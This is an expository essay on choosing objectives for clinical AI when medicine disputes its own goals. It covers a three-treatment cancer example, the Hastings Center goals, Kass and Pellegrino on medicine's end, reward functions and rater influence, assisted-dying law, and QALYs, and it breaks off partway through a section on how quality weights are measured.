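# Setting objectives for clinical AI when medicine disputes its own goals

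## What medicine is for, and how a clinical AI acquires an objective

Clinical AI is software that learns from data and helps with medical decisions, for example by estimating a patient's risk, reading a scan, recommending a treatment or answering a question in ordinary language. Every such system has an objective, which is whatever its makers built, trained or graded it to achieve. The objective is often uncontroversial, as when a program is meant to find fractures on X-rays. It can be disputed when a treatment serves one purpose of medicine at the expense of another, because doctors and philosophers have long disagreed about what those purposes are and which comes first. They usually call such a purpose an end of medicine, meaning a purpose that makes an activity properly medical, such as healing or relieving suffering.

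In a hypothetical case that illustrates the difficulty, a patient with incurable cancer can have one of three treatments. The quality weight in the table measures how good a state of health is, where 1 is full health and 0 is being dead.

| Treatment | Expected survival | Quality weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | 14 months | 0.50 |
| B | 11 months | 0.70 |
| C | 8 months | 0.85 |

A system designed to maximize length of life will recommend A, while one designed to maximize comfort per month will recommend C, with which the patient will die six months sooner. Neither system is mistaken about cancer. Better prognostic data might change the survival estimates from 14 months to 13 or from 8 to 9, but no amount of it would establish which objective is right. The designer also can't eliminate any treatment as a bad option, because each one beats every other on either time or comfort.

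Some writers hold that medicine has one proper goal and that a system should serve it. Others combine length and quality of life into a single measure, let each patient's values set the objective, or leave the choice to a public procedure. All of them are responding to the same problem, which is that medicine has many statements of its purposes but hardly any are specific enough for a programmer to work out what to do with A, B and C.

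### Four goals without a ranking

The best-known statement came in 1996 from the Hastings Center, a bioethics research institute in New York State. Daniel Callahan, its co-founder, had concluded that every country was having a health care crisis, whatever the state of its finances, and that reformers were arguing about means when they should have been arguing about ends. The project brought together teams from fourteen countries, with physicians and nurses working beside philosophers, theologians, politicians and lawyers. Its papers appeared in 1999 as a book edited by Hanson and Callahan, *The Goals of Medicine*. The group settled on four goals:

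1. to prevent disease and injury, and to promote and maintain health;
2. to relieve the pain and suffering that maladies cause;
3. to care for and cure people with a malady, and to care for those whom nobody can cure;
4. to avoid premature death and to pursue a peaceful one.

Anderson (2007) remarked in *What we talk about when we talk about goals* that one might quibble over the wording but could hardly dispute the substance. That is true, and it is also why the list helps so little with the cancer patient. The first goal scarcely applies to her, since she is already ill. The second favours C. The third requires that she receive care, which she could have with any of the three treatments. The fourth gives conflicting guidance, since avoiding premature death favours A while pursuing a peaceful death may well favour C. Whether a death at 8 months would be premature presumably depends on whether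 she is 45 or 90.

The group did have leanings. In a passage that Anderson quotes, Hanson and Callahan complained that modern medicine had put saving and extending life above relieving suffering and pursuing a peaceful death, and they urged readers to ask how the goals should fit together. *‘The very best’ medicine is at stake worldwide*, a trade-press account of the report, records a call to move priorities away from highly technical cures and towards prevention and care. The group also wanted care of the dying to count as much as care of those who will go on living. A designer who shared these leanings would be warier of A, but she would still lack a trade-off weight, which is the amount of one end that a decision rule gives up for a unit of another. The four goals are compatible with recommending C over A, which treats a rise in quality from 0.50 to 0.85 as worth the loss of six months,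 and with recommending A, which treats the six months as worth more.

The wording of the goals also matters. In *Managing the moral expansion of medicine*, Hofmann (2022) observes that a long debate over medicine's proper goals has produced no consensus, and that each of the four goals can be interpreted in many ways. For example, biomarker testing and cancer screening both fit the goal of preventing disease, but both can lead doctors to diagnose and treat conditions that would never have troubled anyone. A clinical AI could therefore serve this first goal, on one reading of it, and cause harm by doing so.

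### One end or several

Philosophers distinguish between calling something *a* goal of medicine and calling it *the* goal. Mathison and Davis use this distinction in *Value Promotion as a Goal of Medicine* to classify accounts of medicine's goals. A monistic account holds that medicine has one goal, which every legitimate medical act must aim at. Their example is the physician and ethicist Leon Kass, for whom that goal is healing. A pluralistic account allows several goals, and Mathison and Davis call it exclusive if it offers a complete list. An inclusive account defends one goal as legitimate and leaves open what other goals there might be.

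Callahan's four goals form an exclusive pluralistic account in which the priority of each goal depends on the situation. This is a reasonable description of good clinical judgement, but it is incomplete as a specification for software. According to Mathison and Davis, a complete pluralist theory would also specify how the goals rank, if they do, and their relative weights. Monism needs no such weights, which is a good part of its appeal to anyone who has to build a system.

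The Swedish philosopher Brülde (2001) went further than most pluralists towards a finished theory. From a review of the literature he drew seven goals that he thought irreducible to one another:

- to improve what patients are able to do;
- to keep the body's structure and workings normal, or make them so again;
- to raise the quality of patients' lives;
- to save lives and lengthen them;
- to help patients cope with their condition;
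- to better the outside circumstances in which people live;
- to support children as they grow and develop.

He then argued that the goals qualify each other. Improving how an organ works, for instance, makes little sense unless the patient can expect a longer or better life from it. According to *The pharmaceuticalisation of life?*, a later discussion of his theory, five of the seven goals are means to the other two, a long life and a high quality of life. This helps a designer who accepts it, because only two goals are left to balance, but those are the two that A and C set against each other.

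Another reason this literature gives a designer less than she might hope for is that most of it is about limits. When a medical society opposes assisted dying on the ground that controlling the time of death is not a goal of medicine, it is defining what a doctor may do at all. Mathison and Davis explicitly say that fitting a goal of medicine is necessary for an act to be permissible, but not sufficient. But hardly any account of the goals of medicine would forbid A, B or C, and any oncologist could offer any of them with a clear conscience. An objective has to rank permissible acts. A doctor can leave the ranking open until she has talked to the patient, but a developer has to write something down beforehand, even if it is only an instruction to ask the patient first.

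Agreement on medicine's goals is also unlikely to come soon. *Goals of Medicine* (2014), a chapter in a medical humanities textbook, describes two camps that disagree even about how to identify those goals. Essentialists try to derive them from the nature of medicine, while social constructionists think societies decide them. The chapter credits the Hastings group with finding common ground. Yet in March 2026, Ncube's *Cure as medicine's constitutive aim* was still defending cure as the aim that makes medicine what it is, against a rival who thinks medicine's core business is understanding and prediction.

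### Where an objective enters a system

Developers have meanwhile kept building clinical systems, and each system has an objective, though usually not because anyone deliberately chose an end of medicine. In *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, a review in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024) trace how value judgements enter at every stage of making and using a model. They start with a formula so simple that, they say, it could hardly be called AI. Directly measuring how fast a patient's kidneys filter blood is onerous, so doctors estimate the rate from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. They use this estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) to diagnose and stage chronic kidney disease, to adjust the doses of many drugs and to decide who may receive or donate a kidney.

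The data come first. Most of the patient groups used to develop the equation consisted of Black and White participants, and nobody knew how well it would work for anyone else. Treatment decisions pose another problem, because medical records contain earlier doctors' choices as well as facts about their patients. Suppose a hospital's oncologists have nearly always chosen the treatment with the longest expected survival. A system that learns to imitate their decisions will recommend A to the cancer patient, even though nobody gave it the objective of prolonging life. The records may also include a date of death for every patient but a note on comfort for only a few.

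Next somebody decides what the model should predict. In the kidney equation the target was accuracy, measured by how close the estimates came to the directly measured rate. Until 2021, guidelines recommended an adjustment for race, which the equation recorded as Black or non-Black, because it brought the estimates closer to the measured values. In 2020 major hospitals began to object that the adjustment could delay a patient's eligibility for a transplant and that it treated race as a fact of biology. A national task force then recommended a new equation, refitted without race, as a balance between performance and equity. Yu and colleagues conclude that concentrating on accuracy, or on some selected outcomes, is already a value judgement. The people who first prioritized accuracy affected access to transplants, even if they had no view about who should get a kidney.

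The eGFR is a measure, a number that stands for something people care about. It is also a proxy, a measure people use because they cannot observe what they want directly or, as here, cannot do so cheaply. The choice of measure can determine which treatment looks best, or it can hide the differences between treatments. A hospital might grade a cancer system on 90-day survival, which is easy to count. On the figures in the table, the patient survives past 90 days under every treatment, so the system would get the same grade whether it recommended A, B or C, and something other than 90-day survival would determine its recommendation.

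Some systems do more than predict. In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions to take, by trial or from past records, and a reward function scores the outcomes. Yu and colleagues describe this function as the component that quantifies how desirable each state is, and they think it is hard to write for medicine because clinical situations and patients' preferences vary. In the cancer case, if the designer awards one point for each month of life, the system learns to prefer A. If she instead awards each month its quality weight, a system that maximises the average over the months lived will choose C. A system that maximises the sum will choose B, because the totals are 14 × 0.50 = 7.0 for A, 11 × 0.70 = 7.7 for B and 8 × 0.85 = 6.8 for C. (The sum is the idea behind the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which health economists use.) The small programming choice between averaging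 and summing therefore changes the length of the patient's life by three months.

The 14 months are a prediction that can be checked later, but the quality weight of 0.50 is someone's judgement that a month in that condition is worth half a month in full health. Yu and colleagues note that medical decision analysis, which dates back to the 1950s, was designed to keep probabilities separate from such value judgements, which it quantifies as utilities. They find that the recent successes of medical AI have largely come without explicit treatment of utilities.

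Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, acquire their values through a longer process. In the first phase, pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, and developers introduce values through their choices about which text to include and remove. In the second phase, fine-tuning, contractors write example answers to sample questions. Other raters rank the model's own answers, and developers use these rankings to train a reward model that scores answers in further training. The raters' instructions therefore play much of the role that a reward function plays in other systems. In the cancer case, the model will come to answer differently depending on whether raters are told to favor answers that keep up a patient's hope or answers that are frank about the quality of the remaining months.

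A few dozen people can substantially change what a model produces. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, the company used about 40 contractors, whom it had screened for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups. Raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Because success was measured by raters' approval, this result doesn't prove that the smaller model gave better advice. For Yu and colleagues, the influence of so few people turns the question of which values a model encodes into a question of whose values they are.

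Acting on a prediction requires someone to set a threshold. Let *p* be the probability that a patient has a condition, *B* the benefit of treating someone who has it, and *H* the harm of treating someone who does not. Treatment is worthwhile on average when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, or when *p* is greater than *H*/(*H* + *B*). The threshold is 10% if the benefit is nine times the harm, and 50% if the two are equal. Two hospitals could run the same model on the same patient and treat her differently solely because they assign different values to *B* and *H*, which no model can derive from a blood sample.

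The review's main clinical example is whether to give growth hormone to a short 14-year-old boy, at the 10th percentile for his age, with no known mutation or other cause. His hormone level peaks at 8 after a stimulation test. The normal level is above 10 in the United States and above 7 in many other countries, so he would be considered deficient in the United States but normal in those countries. Yu and colleagues think this difference accounts for only part of the controversy, and that at least as much of it comes from people weighing the risks and benefits differently.

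They used the boy to illustrate the last point of entry, the prompt, which is the text that a user or a hospital gives a language model. They put his case to GPT-4, a leading model of the time, and told it to take the perspective of the treating physician, then of the insurance company, then of the parents. The facts of the case stayed the same, but the instructions steered the model towards different values. Because this was a single case with abridged answers, it shows that such steering is possible but not how strong or reliable it is. Leaving out the role would not have made the model neutral, because its default recommendation comes from its training data and its raters. Since hospitals and software firms usually build a language model into a larger product, a doctor may be reading answers to a prompt that she did not write and has never seen.

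### The parties and their ends

Yu and colleagues sketch how the five parties in the growth-hormone case might differ. The endocrinologist weighs two years of daily injections and rare adverse effects against little or no gain in height. The boy may feel that even a chance of 2 centimetres is worth the trouble. His parents, the drug company and the payer (the insurer or public body that pays for treatment) may each have a different view.

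The cancer patient's case is no simpler. She may want to be alive for a wedding ten months from now, which rules out C and makes B look better than A. Her family may want as much time with her as they can get. Her oncologist may be wary of A after seeing too many patients spend their last months in the condition it would bring. The hospital has survival figures to report, and the payer has to consider what each additional month costs. All of them could be acting in good faith, yet each could produce a different system if allowed to write the prompt or the reward function.

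Developers choose the training data and hire and instruct the raters before any hospital buys the product, but they are easy to overlook in such a list because they never meet the patient. A clinician can override a recommendation when she sees that it does not suit her patient. She will find it much harder to notice that a system has favoured A all along if she was also trained to aim for a longer life.

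## The view that medicine has one proper end

A clinician could more easily notice that a system always favours A if she had an independent standard of what medicine is for. Some physicians and philosophers believe that such a standard exists and that nobody needs to choose it, because medicine's duties follow from the nature of medical practice. They usually call this view the internal morality of medicine. If they are right, a developer who writes an objective has to understand medicine but does not have to weigh the wishes of patients, payers and hospitals against each other.

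The best-known defenders of this view are Kass and another American physician and ethicist, Edmund Pellegrino. They agreed that the doctor at the bedside serves one end but disagreed about what it is. Both wrote about doctors, so a developer has to infer what objective each would give a machine.

### Health and only health

Kass, in *Regarding the end of medicine and the pursuit of health*, an essay of 1975, thought that American doctors had gained great technical power just as they lost sight of what it was for. People were bringing them every kind of problem, from sagging bodies to crime, and a doctor without a clear end would become "a scalpel for hire". His argument runs roughly as follows:

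1. Medicine is an art, meaning a rational activity that directs its powers towards an end.
2. Medical technique can produce many good things, but that does not make each of them medicine's end.
3. Health is a real condition of living bodies, which people discover and do not invent.
4. Doctors are experts in that condition and in how to restore it. They have no special competence in happiness, virtue or social order.
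5. Health, and only health, is therefore the doctor's proper business.

Much of the essay argues that health is real, because if health were whatever a society valued, medicine's end would also depend on what that society valued. Kass defines health as "the well-working of the organism as a whole", and gives the example of a dog that loses a hind leg and, without being taught, shifts the other towards the middle of its body and runs. The social critic Peter Sedgwick had argued that illness is a human invention, since potato blight is a blight only to people who want potatoes. Kass replies that a deer can be full of cancer whether or not anyone cares about deer. He thinks a patient's complaints nearly always count as evidence about her health, but her wishes do not determine what health is.

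He then listed the false goals that tempt doctors. One was pleasure, and his examples were a surgeon who removed a woman's normal breast because it interfered with her golf swing, vasectomy for family planning, antibiotics for patients who simply want to take something, and the killing of patients who ask to die. He also rejected happiness in its fuller sense, and blamed the World Health Organization for making it the doctor's concern by defining health as complete physical, mental and social well-being. He denied that making people better behaved, for example by operating on the brains of violent criminals, was a goal of medicine. He accepted that several of these aims were good, but thought they were jobs for parents, teachers, clergy and legislators.

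Kass also rejected, with some misgivings, the prolongation of life as a proper end of medicine. He acknowledged that health requires being alive, but argued that the two are different and that a profession aimed at preventing death would have bodily immortality as its ideal. He cited calculations that eradicating heart disease, cancer and stroke would add only six or seven years to life expectancy at birth, and no more than two at age 65. When a doctor treats an elderly woman after a heart attack, he argued, the aim is to restore her circulation and return her to her former activities, and if that works, she will keep herself alive.

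An AI system that followed this account would be rewarded for restoring or preserving bodily function, not for survival as such. A hospital could not grade it on 90-day survival, because Kass denied that statistics of death and disease measure health. He wanted researchers to find better measures, and he admired studies by Lester Breslow and colleagues in Los Angeles. They had devised a rough score of physical health and found that it rose with how many of seven ordinary good habits a person kept, such as not smoking and eating breakfast. People over 75 who kept all seven were about as healthy as people aged 35 to 44 who kept fewer than three.

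The system would also have to refuse many requests. It could not help parents choose a child's sex, suggest a drug to lift a healthy person's mood, or assist a suicide. Its makers could not train it on patient satisfaction either, since a patient who gets the antibiotic she asked for may be satisfied but no healthier.

For the patient with incurable cancer, these rules remove the simplest argument for A, which is that it keeps her alive longest, but they don't settle which treatment she should have. If the quality weights measured only how well her body works, C would give her the highest level of health, and B, which has the highest sum, would give her the most health in total. Kass says that health admits of degrees, but he offers no rule for trading its degree against its duration, so a doctor who accepts health as medicine's only end would still face that trade-off.

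His account also gives the least guidance when she is sickest. Once there is no reasonable hope of recovery, he wrote, the doctor comforts the patient as a friend and "not especially or uniquely as a physician". A system whose only objective was health would have very little to aim for in her last weeks.

### The good of the patient

Pellegrino, in *The Moral Foundations of the Patient–Physician Relationship*, started from the meeting between a sick person and a healer, which gave him more to say about the dying. His argument also goes step by step:

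1. People in every culture fall ill. Illness takes away some of a person's freedom, makes her anxious and leaves her dependent on someone with more knowledge.
2. A doctor who offers to help makes a promise. Pellegrino calls this the act of profession: the doctor declares that she has the necessary knowledge and will use it in the patient's interest.
3. What the patient seeks, and what the doctor has promised, is healing. That means restoring health where possible, and comfort and care where it is not.
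4. The end of clinical medicine is therefore the good of the patient, and the doctor's duties are whatever the promise requires. No patient seeks help in order to be harmed, for instance, so the duty not to harm needs no outside theory.

Pellegrino believed that people discover medicine's end and cannot set it for themselves. In *The "Telos" of Medicine and the Good of the Patient* (2005), he distinguishes ends, which lie in the nature of an activity, from goals and purposes, which people assign to it. By his account, he was the only contributor to the Hastings Center project, the source of the four goals, who did not prefer to settle medicine's goals by public discussion. According to *Recta Ratio Agibilium in a medical context*, a study of his thought, he worried about this approach because doctors who simply conform to their society's morals may conform to Nazi experimentation or the torture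 of political prisoners. Developers have the same reason to be careful about a system that learns its aims from what its society currently approves of.

Pellegrino put the four components of the patient's good in lexical order. This means a lower component counts only after the higher ones are satisfied, however much of the lower one is at stake.

| Rank | Component | What it covers | How it might bear on the cancer case |
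|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spiritual good | What the patient takes life to be for, in religious terms or not | A belief that she must accept every chance of longer life would decide for A |
| 2 | Human good | Her dignity and her capacity to reason and choose | Nobody may choose for her without asking |
| 3 | Personal good | Her own balance of benefits and burdens | A wedding in ten months counts against C |
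| 4 | Medical good | What competent treatment can do for body and mind, including relief of pain | The survival and symptom estimates for A, B and C |

A blood transfusion may be medically indicated for a Jehovah's Witness, but in Pellegrino's view it could never heal her, because it would violate her highest good. A system that followed him would therefore discard any option that conflicted with the patient's deepest beliefs or her dignity, then rank the rest by her own view of the benefits and burdens, informed by the medical facts, rather than by adding up scores. If her faith has no bearing on the choice, her own priorities will decide it.

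Under Pellegrino's theory, two patients with the same cancer could receive different recommendations, which is surprising for a theory that gives medicine one proper end. But doctors may not simply do whatever the patient wants. Pellegrino held that a doctor must not expose a patient to risks that outweigh the benefits, even if she consents. He saw no obligation to provide futile treatment, and he thought that doctors and patients may not use each other as mere means.

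Hospitals are least likely to have information about the components at the top of the order. Medical records contain many test results, sometimes a patient's preferences, and rarely what she thinks her life is for. Pellegrino recognized a similar problem with infants and patients in a permanent vegetative state. Doctors can still judge their medical good and their good as human beings, but must rely on parents or other surrogates for the rest. A system that used only the record would have this problem even with patients who could speak for themselves.

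Kass and Pellegrino both claimed to find the end of medicine in its nature, but their accounts would lead a developer to build different systems. Kass regarded patients' wishes as a temptation for doctors, while Pellegrino ranked them above medical benefit. Pellegrino also thought that healing could continue after cure had become impossible, but Kass didn't consider comforting the dying distinctively medical. Ng and Saad (2021) found in *Re-Examining the idea of internal morality in medicine* that writers use "internal morality" for irreconcilable ideas. A developer therefore has to choose between accounts of medicine's end, although the disagreement doesn't prove that medicine has no single end.

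### What a machine may decide

Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, apply Pellegrino's theory to AI-assisted care. Their argument implies that developers should not try to build medicine's end into a machine. Pellegrino divided clinical judgement into three questions: what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. They argue that software can help with diagnosis and set out the possible treatments, but that deciding what should be done requires practical wisdom (the ability to see what is right in a particular case) and someone who can answer for the decision. A machine cannot perform the act of profession, because it cannot commit itself to anyone. In the cancer case, the system would supply the table and leave the choice to the patient and her doctor.

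The argument is not hostile to AI. If a tool demonstrably reduces errors, Omeljančiuk and colleagues think that a clinician who ignores it without good reason fails in her professional duty. But her duty is to consult the tool, not to defer to it. They cite work by Rosenbacke and colleagues on what happens when an AI agrees with a clinician's first assessment. Clinicians tend to accept the agreement uncritically, which leads to errors in an estimated 5% to 30% of decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the system are. To protect clinicians' judgement they propose five requirements:

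- clinical judgement takes priority, so that a clinician can always set a recommendation aside;
- nobody forces clinicians to follow the software, whether by rule or by the design of the workflow;
- clinicians can trace how a system reached its output and understand its limits;
- patients know when AI contributes to their care;
- clinicians choose which of the available tools to use in a given case.

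The ban on forced automation is probably the most useful to a developer, because it applies to particular designs. For example, an image-reading program might move straight to the next scan when a radiologist accepts its finding, but ask her for a justification when she disagrees. The European Union's AI Act already requires that people be able to override high-risk systems. Omeljančiuk and colleagues reply that a busy clinician may be able to override a system and still accept its output because that is easier. They also point out that the Act addresses whether a system is safe to operate, but not whether using it is right for a particular patient.

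It is hard to limit a clinical AI system to the question of what can be done, because any list of treatments has to leave some out and put one first. A developer who shows survival in large type and quality of life in a footnote is partly telling the doctor what should be done. Omeljančiuk and colleagues want clinicians to know about such assumptions, which would help, but someone still has to decide which assumptions to build in.

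They also make two different kinds of claim about machines. They argue that a machine cannot make a promise or bear responsibility, which does not depend on how capable the machine is. They also claim that AI cannot recognize when a standard protocol should give way to a patient's dignity. This second claim is about ability, and they offer no test of a current system to support it.

Pellegrino's theory is also in some tension with Omeljančiuk and colleagues' view that a patient's right to consent should not extend to limiting the clinician's choice of tools, including AI. A patient who wants no machine involved in her care is expressing a view of her own good, which Pellegrino ranked above the medical good. Omeljančiuk and colleagues say they preferred his framework to a list of ethical principles partly because developers might write such a list into software that then overrules the clinician.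 The theory therefore appeals to them partly because it is hard to turn into an objective.

### Whether the end comes from inside medicine

The bioethicist Robert Veatch denied that anyone could derive morality from the ends of medical practice. He imagined a society that relies on its surgeons to castrate priests so that they can sing in its rites. These surgeons would be filling an established role, but studying that role would not tell them whether to keep filling it. Veatch gave three reasons: medicine contains many roles with different ends, a single role can have several ends that conflict, and the ends of any practice must come from outside it, from the basic purposes of human life.

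Pellegrino accounted for the variety of roles by confining his claim to clinical medicine, the use of medical knowledge to heal a particular sick person. He accepted that laboratory science, prevention and public health have ends of their own. This restriction makes little difference to a bedside doctor, but it matters more for software. A hospital might use one model to advise on treatment, select people for screening and plan its beds, and his theory would directly govern only the advice on treatment.

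Pellegrino resolves conflicts between medicine's ends by ranking them in a lexical order. In *A Method in Search of a Purpose* (2001), the philosopher John Arras doubted that reflection on medicine could supply such an order. Confidentiality may well be a duty internal to medicine, since patients will not confide in doctors they cannot trust. But a psychiatrist's duty to warn someone whom a patient has credibly threatened comes from concern for the vulnerable, which is not specific to medicine. Arras says the same about informed consent, which came to medicine from law and liberal philosophy in the early 1970s, over the protests of many doctors. Pellegrino would reply that respecting a patient's choices is part of her good as a human being, but he would then need an account of what is good for human beings.

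Veatch's point about ends coming from outside applies to Pellegrino's account, which draws on natural law, the doctrine that reason can discover what is good for people as such. In *Pellegrino, MacIntyre, and the internal morality of clinical medicine*, Symons (2019) counts this dependence on an external idea of human flourishing among the forceful objections to the theory. The others he discusses are that it is too rigid to engage with contemporary value systems and that it does not fit a rapidly changing medicine.

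Symons looks for replies in the work of Alasdair MacIntyre, the philosopher whose account of social practices Pellegrino built on. MacIntyre's attention to history and culture could make the theory less rigid, and what he calls Aristotle's "metaphysical biology" could ground human flourishing in the kind of animal people are. If this works, medicine's end would rest on a theory of human life, so a developer who relied on it would be taking a side on natural law as well as on medicine.

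Another reply does not rely on natural law. *Internal morality of medicine and physician autonomy* (2019) borrows John Rawls's distinction between justifying a practice and justifying the rules within it. Society can justify having a medical profession by the benefits it brings, while its doctors exercise their skills autonomously. Similarly, a judge applies the law without asking in each case whether society is better off for having courts. Veatch could then be right about where medicine's purpose comes from, and doctors could still have rules of their own. But this is less than Kass wanted, because if medicine is justified by its benefit to society, society presumably has some say in what counts as a benefit.

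### Contraception and childbirth

In a 2016 chapter, *Goals of Medicine*, the philosopher Christopher Boorse tested the view that medicine has one proper end against history. If Western medicine began with the Hippocratic doctors of ancient Greece, it accepted contraception from the start, for reasons that had nothing to do with health. If it began in the second half of the nineteenth century, the only other date he finds plausible, one of its original treatments was pain relief in childbirth. Labour pain is a normal part of a healthy process, so a doctor who relieves it is not fighting disease. Some Victorian doctors objected to the practice, and critics such as Charles Meigs called the pain "physiological", but Queen Victoria took chloroform, including at the birth of her last child in 1857.

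These cases refute the claim that doctors have always confined themselves to health. They are weaker evidence against Kass, who knew that doctors performed vasectomies for family planning but denied that this was medicine. He would also have to deny that relieving labour pain is medicine, unless it served some healing purpose, as he thought sweetening a bitter medicine does. A system with health as its only objective would count the risks of an epidural but not the pain relief. Pellegrino includes pain relief in the medical good, but he took health to mean making someone whole again, and Boorse asks how merely blocking a sensation can do that.

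*Internal morality of medicine and physician autonomy* argues, in reply to Boorse, that medicine is "pathocentric", or centred on disease. Even if most of what doctors do is centred on disease, it doesn't follow that contraception is an improper use of their skills.

Boorse recognizes a further goal, the patient's total well-being. He thinks the seven goals in Brülde's theory reduce to this one, because a long life is valuable only insofar as it is good. Total well-being is a single end, which might appeal to those who believe medicine has only one, but it readmits much of what Kass excluded. A developer who adopted it would also need a theory of what makes a life go well. Boorse still holds that a doctor must refuse a request that she is sure would damage the patient, such as the amputation of two healthy legs. He derives this limit from the trust that clients place in any professional.

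### Suffering as a second obligation

The physician Eric Cassell thought that doctors who concentrate on the body can harm the person. *The Nature of Suffering and the Goals of Medicine* (Cassell, 1982) describes a 35-year-old sculptor whose breast cancer had spread. Her doctors were competent and kind, but she suffered from the treatment as well as the disease. Radiation disfigured her breast more than she had expected. Surgery to remove her ovaries, along with the drugs she took, left her obese, hairy and without sexual desire. A tumour above the collarbone weakened the hand she sculpted with. Each time she responded to treatment, a new symptom appeared, until she was afraid to hope.

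Cassell defined suffering as severe distress associated with events that threaten the intactness of the person. Pain can cause suffering but is not the same thing. He described a patient who controlled the pain in her leg with small doses of codeine while she believed it was sciatica, but needed much more once she learned it came from cancer. People with kidney stones may writhe in pain and still say they are not suffering, because they know what the pain is. Cassell concluded that relieving suffering and curing disease are "twin obligations".

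Kass's view has room for only one of the two goals. Pellegrino's can accept both as parts of healing, but then they can conflict. Treatment A does more to delay the cancer patient's death, but it may make her suffer more. It may equally make her suffer less, if she cannot bear the thought of dying in eight months.

A developer who chose the relief of suffering as the objective would also have difficulty measuring it. Cassell thought the only way to learn whether someone is suffering is to ask her. A pain score is a poor proxy, because the same pain can be tolerable or unbearable depending on what it means to the patient. The quality weight of 0.50 for treatment A applies to a state of health, but if that state includes a weak hand, a sculptor might suffer from it much more than a singer.

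### Assisted dying

The duty to relieve suffering and the prohibition on killing conflict when a patient asks for help to die. The Hippocratic Oath, which Pellegrino reprints, has the doctor swear not to give a deadly drug to anyone who asks for it, and Arras notes that the profession has opposed assisted suicide almost universally ever since. Medical societies have opposed it on the ground that it falls outside medicine's goals. Boorse considers the Oath weak evidence of what ancient doctors believed, because it was probably atypical of Hippocratic medicine and may date from long after the classical period. If the Oath is set aside, he says, assisted suicide becomes another treatment ancient doctors accepted that did not aim at health.

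Arras thinks that reflection on medicine supports both sides of the dispute over lethal prescriptions equally well. A doctor can argue that she is a healer and healers do not kill, or that she must relieve suffering and, in a few extreme cases, only a lethal prescription will do it. He finds no principle within medicine that ranks one duty above the other.

In *The internal morality of medicine* (2001), the ethicists Franklin Miller and Howard Brody describe this morality as a set of goals for clinical medicine, together with duties that limit how doctors may pursue them. They allow it to evolve and don't base it on a fixed essence of medicine. In their view, the old rule against killing has lost some of its relative weight. They argue that a lethal prescription can be the last in a long series of steps doctors take to relieve suffering, so a doctor might be justified in providing one in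 rare cases without any appeal to a patient's right to die.

Arras asks why doctors should have noticed this only now, after centuries of practice. His answer, which he calls a hunch, is that outside pressure from the patients' rights movement, consumerism and the decline of medical authority shifted the weights. Even if he is right, outsiders may have pushed doctors to see what their own values already implied. His stronger point is that Miller and Brody allow external values into the final judgement, so their internal morality can no longer settle a case by itself.

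Boorse complains that Miller and Brody's theory is too complex to give definite answers in disputed cases. For example, they oppose doctors' participation in executions. But Boorse does not think their reasons would show that a doctor was wrong to give his own patient, a condemned prisoner, a lethal injection if the prisoner asked for it instead of the electric chair and the state agreed.

Legislators have meanwhile been changing what doctors may do. Delaware enacted an assisted dying law in May 2025, and New York's was due to take effect on 5 August 2026. King (2026) reports in *Catholic groups win injunction in right-to-die law case* that Catholic groups obtained an injunction in the week before that date, while another challenge to the law failed. The Illinois law took effect on 12 September. Meisel (2026) reports in *Judge declines to block Illinois’ ‘medical aid in dying’ law* that disability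 rights advocates asked a federal judge to stop it, arguing that it was discriminatory and needed more state oversight, but the judge refused. Henao profiled one of the law's leading supporters, Deb Robertson, for the Associated Press in *She lived to see ‘Deb’s law’ take effect*. Robertson had campaigned for the law after learning that she had a rare cancer.

A legislature can permit an act without making it part of medicine. Kass mentions proposals for a separate profession of "mercy killers", which would have let doctors keep to healing. But the objections in the Illinois case were about discrimination and oversight, and they don't depend on a theory of what medicine is for. This fits Arras's view that people have to settle such disputes with values from outside medicine.

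Agreement about medicine's aim does not seem to produce agreement about assisted dying either. In the interviews behind *Perspectives and attitudes of South African medical professionals towards active euthanasia*, most participants on both sides named relieving suffering and promoting well-being or quality of life as medicine's primary aim. All the opponents thought euthanasia would violate their oath to do no harm. Some supporters agreed that it conflicted with traditional medical values, but wanted those values to change. The interviews cannot show how common each opinion is, only that people can share an aim and draw opposite conclusions from it.

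Suppose a terminally ill woman in Illinois asks her hospital's AI system how to request drugs to end her life. A system that followed Kass would have to decline to help her. One that followed Miller and Brody might first ask what else could relieve her suffering, and treat the drugs as a last resort. The developer of either system could claim to be following the internal morality of medicine.

Arras would keep a smaller internal morality of duties that help make medical practice possible and give doctors a professional identity. These include keeping confidences, doing no harm and putting the patient's welfare before one's own income. A developer could use these duties as constraints on a system, whatever its objective. For example, the system should not disclose what the cancer patient tells it or steer her towards the treatment that earns the hospital the most money. Following both rules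 would still give it no reason to prefer A, B or C.

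## The view that length and quality of life can be put on one scale

Health economists have a measure that ranks A, B and C without first settling what medicine is for. The quality-adjusted life year (QALY) combines how long a person lives with how good her health is during that time. A year in full health counts as 1 QALY, and so do two years at a quality weight of 0.5. If her health changes, an analyst divides her remaining life into periods and adds them up:

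QALYs = *q*₁*t*₁ + *q*₂*t*₂ + … + *q*ₙ*t*ₙ

Here *t* is the length of each period in years and *q* is its quality weight. The cancer patient has a single weight under each treatment, so the formula gives the same totals as before, with B (7.7 quality-adjusted months) ahead of A (7.0) and C (6.8).

However, a small increase in A's weight would erase B's lead. A's 14 months would match B's total of 7.7 at a weight of 0.55 (7.7 ÷ 14), so A overtakes B at any higher weight. C would need a weight above 0.96 to overtake B. The choice between A and B therefore depends on whether a month under A is worth 0.50 or a little more than 0.55 of a healthy month, and on who decides that.

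### How a state of health gets a number

The standard gamble is one of two classic ways to find a quality weight. An interviewer describes a state of health and asks someone to choose between living in it for the rest of her life and taking a treatment that restores full health with probability *p* and kills her at once with probability 1 − *p*. The interviewer varies *p* until the person finds the two options equally good. Full health scores 1 and being dead scores 0, so the gamble, and therefore the state, has a weight of *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*. A weight of 0.50 for treatment A would mean that she would accept an even chance of immediate death to escape the condition it leaves her in.

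The time trade-off leaves out the risk. The respondent chooses between a period *t* in the state and a shorter period *x* in full health, and the interviewer adjusts *x* until she has no preference between the two. The weight is then *x* ÷ *t*, so 0.50 means that 14 months under A are worth 7 months in full health.

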